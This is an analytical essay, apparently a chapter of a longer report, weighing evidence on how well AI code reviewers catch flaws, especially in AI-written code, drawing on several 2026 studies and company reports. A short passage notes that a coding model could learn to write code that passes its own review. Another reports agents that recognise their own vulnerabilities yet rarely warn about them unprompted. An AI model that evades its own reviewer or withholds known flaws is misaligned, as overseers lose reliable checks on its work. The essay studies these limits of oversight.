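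Two studies from 2026 gave models their own vulnerable code. The one with more flaws, *Broken by Default* (April 2026), used 89 pieces of code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The study asked each model to check the code it had written for security vulnerabilities, and together the models identified 70 of the 89 pieces (78.7%) as vulnerable. CodeQL, a widely used program that searches code for known patterns of flaws, had found none.

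The more recent study is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). In November, the researchers had agents fill in missing code in five C and C++ projects, at 20 places where the original code had once had a memory-safety flaw. Each project also contained similar insecure code elsewhere. When an agent reproduced the flaw, the researchers asked it in the same conversation whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. They counted an answer as correct only if it identified that flaw.

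| Model | Found its own flaw when asked | Warned about it without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 11.8% |

The models could therefore recognize most of these flaws when asked, but didn't avoid them while writing the code. This is encouraging for review as a separate step. Sun and colleagues asked their question inside the original conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found that models were more likely to approve insecure patches. A review in a fresh context might therefore find more flaws, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

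When asked separately to explain their code, the agents said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar, vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. The researchers confirmed the influence by changing only that other code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code without the target flaw in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. The difference averaged 35 percentage points across five models. It was about 8 points for three models on web applications, where the existing code was only an example that the agents could ignore.

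A reviewer that opens the rest of the project would see the same bad example and might take the unsafe pattern as the project's convention. The agents still found most of the flaws with that code in view, but they had been asked directly to look for bugs. A reviewer that mainly checks whether a change fits the project could do worse.

Neither study gives a false alarm rate, because the models reviewed only vulnerable code. The strict models in *BOBA* showed that a reviewer can reject many faulty programs without being good at telling them from correct ones. Sun and colleagues' count reduces this problem because the reviewer had to name the right flaw, but it doesn't show how many nonexistent flaws the same reviewer would report in secure code.

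A reviewer with this level of recall would miss many flaws even if it raised no false alarms. If it caught 70% of Fable 5.1's 89 insecure patches and approved all 67 secure ones, 27 of the 94 approved patches (29%) would be insecure. The 70% comes from different code, so this is only a rough guide.

The evidence on which types of flaw reviewers miss is also thin. Sun and colleagues studied only memory-safety flaws, where models write secure code most often, so their results may not apply to missing ownership checks. Caridad's breakdown by type of bug covers ordinary faults as well as security flaws. None of these studies measures both recall for each type of security flaw and false alarms on model-written code.

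LSCBench could supply the material for such a study. Its six models wrote 2,347 working programs, of which 1,773 failed the security tests and 574 passed. Researchers could give both groups to each model in new sessions and record which flaws it found and how many secure programs it rejected.

### Reviews of existing code

Studies of other code measure recall and precision more fully, but they show less about how models handle their own mistakes. The design company Figma tested its AI reviewers on 66 real vulnerabilities that human reviewers and conventional analysis tools had missed. Claude Code and Codex together caught 75.8% of them, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec in August 2026. Figma runs both because they catch different bugs. Its code base is ten years old, so people probably wrote many of the flaws.

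Figma also raised the precision of its reviews from 15% to 80% by labeling false alarms from eight weeks of pull requests and giving the reviewers a policy based on 68 past decisions. The policy contains the kind of local rule that a specification often leaves out. But Figma updates the policy whenever someone finds a new bug, and if some of the 66 vulnerabilities helped shape it, the recall figure is too high for new kinds of flaws.

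Finding a flaw is also easier than removing it. *SecProbe* (September 2026) gave agents 353 vulnerable repositories to inspect and repair. No combination of model and agent software fully passed more than 30% of the tasks. The best average score was about 76 out of 100, compared with 44.5 for the unrepaired code, so agents often fixed part of the problem. A team that lets its reviewer correct the code therefore needs to run security tests on the corrected version too.

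### The PHP audits

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws could let an attacker read a server's memory or, in some setups, take control of the server. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that they affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old.

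Researchers at the security company Calif found the PHP flaws in August using GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026). The audit was part of a program that pairs models with human experts. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), a security consultant said that a person chose where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004.

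The flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a list or an object. PHP then jumps straight to its cleanup code, which treats the half-finished data as complete. A carefully designed web request can exploit this to run an attacker's commands, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains. Ordinary requests rarely exhaust memory at that moment, so years of normal use and functional testing could miss the flaw.

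The models discovered only part of the problem themselves. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying issue for two years without treating it as urgent. People had identified some of the weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Much of the models' contribution was to help show that an attack was possible. That skill is valuable in a reviewer because a team is more likely to fix a flaw when it has seen a working attack.

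The audits are strong evidence that models can help experts find critical flaws in software that people have used and inspected for years. They provide much less evidence about whether a model finds flaws in its own code. People wrote the affected PHP code, so the model wasn't checking its own reasoning or habits. The experts also directed a long search for one kind of weakness, whereas an automatic reviewer usually gets one code change and no hint about where to look for flaws. Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts."

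The audits don't give a recall figure either, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in PHP. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the same two flaws separately, also with AI tools. Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Calif had used. These later finds make it less likely that the first was luck, but searches that rely on the same model also tend to miss the same flaws.

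## Evidence from deployed review tools

In an experiment, researchers can count the faults a review tool misses because they know where the faults are. Everyday use produces far more data, but no list of the faults in the code. GitHub's records show which tool reviewed a change, where it commented, whether someone then edited the code, and whether a maintainer merged it.

These records don't show faults that nobody noticed. Suppose the shop's coding agent opens a pull request with `amount >= 100` and the misguided $90 test. The test passes, the AI reviewer leaves no comments, and the developer merges the change. If the agent had written `>` and a correct test, the record would look the same. Most figures from deployed tools therefore provide some evidence about precision, or about how much developers like the comments, but very little about recall.

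### Which products review which code

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted how often AI tools review AI-written code, using public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They attributed a pull request to an agent only if its text or the account behind it contained the product's signature, such as the credit line that Claude Code adds. They discarded about 1.7 million candidates, nearly all because the only evidence of an agent was the branch name, which users can choose freely. Caridad relied partly on branch names, so some of his labels may be wrong.

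That left 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, another product reviewed it in 45,269, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. Nearly all of this activity is recent. In the first quarter of 2025, 40 pull requests had same-product review and 57 had cross-product review. By the third quarter, those counts had risen to 57,080 and 25,492.

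| Product that wrote the code | Same product reviewed | Another product reviewed | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |

Copilot accounts for four-fifths of the same-product total. Without the pull requests that Copilot wrote, the two kinds of review are almost equally common (41,703 and 37,754). The figure for Claude Code is low partly because Anthropic released its own review service only five weeks before the data end.

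These numbers don't measure how often a model reviews its own code, because they track products, and a product's maker can replace its model or offer a choice of several. Cursor, for example, can run GPT-5.5. If Codex reviewed a pull request that Cursor had written with that model, the study would count a cross-product review even if Codex was running the same model. A review within a single product can also involve different models. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an internal tool that uses models from three developers: Claude, GPT and Kimi. Public records rarely show which model a product used.

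Some of the results seem to contradict the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in their experiments, since a lenient reviewer would presumably comment less on its own code. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented about 65% more on their own code, while Codex averaged about 0.9 comments on both. But the higher averages come mostly from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and a product's own pull requests may differ from the others in size, programming language and project. The number of comments also doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

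Comparisons with a single reviewer have the same weakness. CodeRabbit, a tool that only reviews, labeled 49.0% of its comments on Copilot's code as potential issues, compared with 29.9% on Codex's. Copilot may have written more bugs, people may have used it on different projects, or CodeRabbit may have raised more false alarms on its code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they can't tell from their data whether writers and reviewers share failures, because they don't know which models the tools used or which faults the code actually contained.

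### How often people take part

An AI review matters more if no person checks the code afterward. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (May 2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues studied who reviewed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
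| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

Agents were the only reviewers for 7,625 of the 12,975 pull requests with a recorded review. People visibly took part in reviewing the other 5,350, about one in six pull requests in the full set. The true share reviewed by people is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

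In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in reviewing a similar share of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But 26% of their comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written code. The remaining comments include short notes such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even a recorded human review may not mean that anyone studied the code.

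AI reviewers took part in about 35% of these pull requests, well above the 8.8% that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. Popular projects may be more likely to install review tools, and the two studies identified agents differently. Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset behind many studies of coding agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about the size of agents' changes, how often maintainers accept them, and how much effort it takes to review them. The results depend on which agents and projects a study includes.

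### Merge rates and useful comments

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) also used AIDev. It compared pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval, rejection or request for changes. Maintainers merged 127 of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed (68.4%). For pull requests with both kinds of reviewer, the merge rate was between 61% and 68%.

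The gap of 23 percentage points is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that AI reviewers can't replace human ones, though the conclusion may be true. Many AI tools comment automatically on every pull request, while people choose which ones to review. If maintainers have no interest in a change, it may get only the automatic review and stay open until someone closes it. The lack of human interest would then explain both the AI-only review and the failure to merge.

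A merge is also a poor measure of whether the review was right. If an AI reviewer notices that a change would break a shop's discount, and the author abandons the change, the review has succeeded but the merge rate falls. Maintainers also look for things that a correct change can lack. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in October. Their willingness to spend time on an AI-written pull request depended on whether it had a clear purpose and limited scope, and on whether someone would take responsibility for it after the merge.

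To explain why so many changes failed, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how useful the comments were on the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviews and that someone had closed without merging. They looked for words associated with critical problems, such as crashes and security flaws, or with important ones, such as poor performance. They then calculated

signal ratio = comments about critical or important problems ÷ all comments

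The ratio was 30% or less for 59 of the 98 pull requests (60.2%). Twelve of the thirteen review tools averaged below 60%, and Copilot averaged 19.8%.

The paper presents this as confirmation that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but it doesn't calculate the ratio for the 127 pull requests that maintainers merged after AI-only review. If the comments on those were just as noisy, noise wouldn't explain the difference.

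The keywords can also miss useful comments. A reviewer might write, "In the issue it's over $100, so this should be `>`", which identifies a real fault without mentioning a crash, security or performance. The account that posts GitHub's security alerts had an average signal ratio of only 27.6%, which also suggests that the keywords miss relevant comments. The researchers checked the matching comments by hand, which removes false matches but doesn't recover useful comments that contained none of the keywords.

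### How often OpenAI's comments lead to changes

A more direct measure is whether the author edits the code after a comment. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments by AI tools. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported a much higher rate for the company's Codex reviewer, with authors making a change after 52.7% of its comments across all the code it reviewed.

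OpenAI's main argument for having one model both write and review code is that checking can take less work than writing. A model may have to search through many possible solutions to write a correct change, but a reviewer needs to find only one flaw in a proposed change. OpenAI also expects both abilities to improve together as the model gets better, but acknowledges that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review.

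OpenAI favors precision over recall in its reviewer because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. It favors recall in the automatic checks it uses while training coding models. Those checks should find as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them. Precision and recall can also improve together. When OpenAI let GPT-5 open the whole repository and run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff.

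OpenAI is unusual in publishing separate figures for AI-written code. Its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors made a change after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. The company concludes that the reviewer is about as effective on code written by OpenAI's own model as on human-written code.

The figures don't support that conclusion very well, because they count only the comments that the reviewer made. Imagine 100 faults in human-written code and 100 in Codex's code:

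| Code by | Faults | Comments | Comments that lead to a fix | Share of comments | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 120 | 60 | 50% | 40 |
| Codex | 100 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 70 |

The same share of comments leads to a fix in both groups, even though the reviewer misses far more of the faults in Codex's code. A misreading shared by Codex and the reviewer would have this effect, because the reviewer would leave no comment on the resulting fault and the share only counts comments.

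In another test, OpenAI measured recall using faults from its own code base that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex found a consistently smaller share of these faults in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that faults in the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify.

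We would expect this result if the model had trouble detecting its own mistakes. But Codex's faults could also be harder for any reviewer to find, and OpenAI didn't publish results for another company's reviewer on the same code. The test leaves out every fault that the earlier review model missed, so it can't measure how often OpenAI's successive reviewers miss the same faults. These figures are a year old, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

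Edits are also an imperfect measure of precision. An author may accept a wrong suggestion because it is easier than arguing, or ignore a correct one. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge comments found it hard when they hadn't written the code. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. Authors also often use Codex to make the suggested changes. If a coding agent responds to the comments without human involvement, the acceptance rate measures agreement between models.

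Every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories now gets an AI review, and Trębacz said that people were starting to rely on it to verify their code. That makes a fault the AI misses more harmful, because a developer who sees a review that reports no problems may read the code less carefully. OpenAI says that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes later, which would be better evidence than acceptance rates, but it gives no numbers.

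### Votes and overrides

Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that 54% of them now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before the tool was introduced. The company built it because the amount of code per engineer had tripled in a year and people often only skimmed the code when reviewing it.

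The increase reflects more active reviews but doesn't measure how many faults they stopped. It may also depend on the size of the changes. The reviewer reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, but on only 31% of those with fewer than 50. If coding agents lead engineers to submit larger changes, the share of pull requests with comments would rise even if the reviewer stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't separate AI-written code from human-written code in its figures, so they can't be used to tell whether Claude reviews its own code less effectively.

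Some findings are clearly valuable. In one case, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its login system. The AI reviewer marked the problem as critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Anthropic's figure of less than 1% of findings marked incorrect is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many findings went unrated or whether the percentage is of all findings or only rated ones. In the customer version, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and voting is optional, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the reviewer posts 1,000 findings and engineers rate 100 of them, 9 negatively, the share marked incorrect is 0.9% of all findings but 9% of the rated ones.

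Votes also depend on how the voter reads the specification. A developer who thinks "over $100" includes $100 would give a thumbs-down to a correct comment about `>=`. That vote would lower the reviewer's measured precision. If Anthropic used the vote to tune its reviewer, as it does with customers' votes, the reviewer could become slightly less likely to raise such points.

At Cloudflare, the AI reviewer can approve a change or block it. Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and reported 159,103 findings. Engineers can override the reviewer by writing "break glass" in a comment, and they did so 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare says this is the number it is proudest of.

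The override rate mostly shows that the reviewer rarely stopped engineers from merging. Engineers have little reason to override an approval, and the system leans heavily toward approving changes, including those with a single warning. It would be more useful to compare overrides with the number of blocked changes, but Cloudflare doesn't give that number. If the reviewer had blocked 3% of merge requests, or about 1,440, the 288 overrides would amount to 20% of the blocks. Engineers also use overrides to ship urgent fixes, so some overrides don't reflect a wrong finding.

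Cloudflare is more open than most companies about what its reviewer misses, which includes changes that break other systems, designs that take the software in the wrong direction, and faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. It doesn't estimate how often any of these get through. Cloudflare also instructs the reviewers to leave out some findings, including theoretical security risks that depend on unlikely conditions. That keeps the average at about 1.2 findings per review but, as at OpenAI, probably reduces recall somewhat.

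### Faults that surface after the merge

Some faults get past review and have to be fixed later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found in September that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. The human rate was therefore about 2.8%.

These figures are minimums for the faults that got through, because a fault has to be noticed before anyone fixes it. A discount error that affects only orders of exactly $100 could easily last longer than a month. The paper also reports that pull requests with and without a later fix looked almost alike in the data available at merge time. It cites a separate model that reads the changed code and predicts later modifications with an AUROC of 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper does not measure how many of the faults a code review could have caught, and leaves that to future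 research.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked whether developers at one company who opened a pull request went on to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labeled pull requests than after others. But they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often. Once the researchers adjusted for this general increase in activity, the difference in bug fixes fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

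The two studies define a fix very differently. The company study counted any later bug fix by the same author in the same repository, whether or not it concerned the earlier change. As a result, it found that a fix followed about 45% of pull requests, ten times the share in *Who Finishes the Job?*. The researchers call their result suggestive because of this loose definition. Counting unrelated fixes could obscure a real increase in faults.

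Researchers can also scan merged code without waiting for complaints. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used the analysis program SonarQube to compare code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by five coding agents. Most of the new problems were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Bugs were less common but often severe. The results show that maintainers merge code with detectable problems, but SonarQube can't find a misread business rule because it doesn't have the business's requirements to check against.

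### A framework that passed its tests

In February 2026, Cloudflare released vinext, an experimental replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* is a first-hand account by Faulkner, an engineering manager who planned the project and directed Claude, which wrote almost every line. For each task, Claude wrote the code and the tests, and Faulkner merged the result if the tests passed. AI agents also reviewed the pull requests, and other agents responded to their comments. The API costs came to about $1,100.

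The project had more than 1,700 tests of its components and 380 that ran it in a browser. Some tests came directly from the Next.js project, so Claude didn't invent all of the expected results. Faulkner also stepped in regularly, because Claude sometimes confidently built something that seemed right but didn't match how Next.js behaved.

Within days, the security company Hacktron examined vinext with its own AI tool, which reported 45 problems. A Hacktron researcher dropped the minor ones and a few false alarms and confirmed 24, four of which the company rated critical, according to Hacktron's *vinext* (2026).

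In the most serious case, vinext could give one user another's login session when both were using a website at the same time. The code passed every test because the tests sent only one request at a time. As with the omissions in the seeded-fault experiments, the expected results were right, but no test created the situation in which the code failed. Cloudflare also lists faults of this kind among the things its AI reviewers struggle with.

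Another flaw came from an unwritten rule. vinext saved the response to one user's request and could then show it to other users. Next.js avoids this by treating requests that contain login details separately, but Hacktron found that this rule is in neither its documentation nor its tests. A model working from those sources could follow them perfectly and still introduce the flaw, as happened with the security tasks in LSCBench.

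The model may have had the knowledge to prevent some of the other flaws. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, said that the agents had repeated security mistakes the Next.js developers once made. When the team told the agents to check the public list of past Next.js flaws, they identified and fixed the problems immediately, according to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*. Sun and colleagues similarly found that the models in their experiment recognized most of the flaws in their own code when asked but rarely mentioned them otherwise.

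A different model wouldn't necessarily have helped. In Hacktron's internal comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught everything the others found, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a lot, and GPT-5.2 did worst. Hacktron gives no numbers and doesn't say which code it used. It also sells security testing, so it benefits when AI-built software looks unsafe.

Cloudflare's team deliberately merged code quickly. Faulkner told Forrester that it knew there were bugs and expected to fix them later, so vinext isn't a fair test of what careful AI review can achieve. Faulkner also doesn't say how the AI reviewers commented on the faulty code, or how many other faults the tests and reviews caught before the release, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the 24 confirmed problems.
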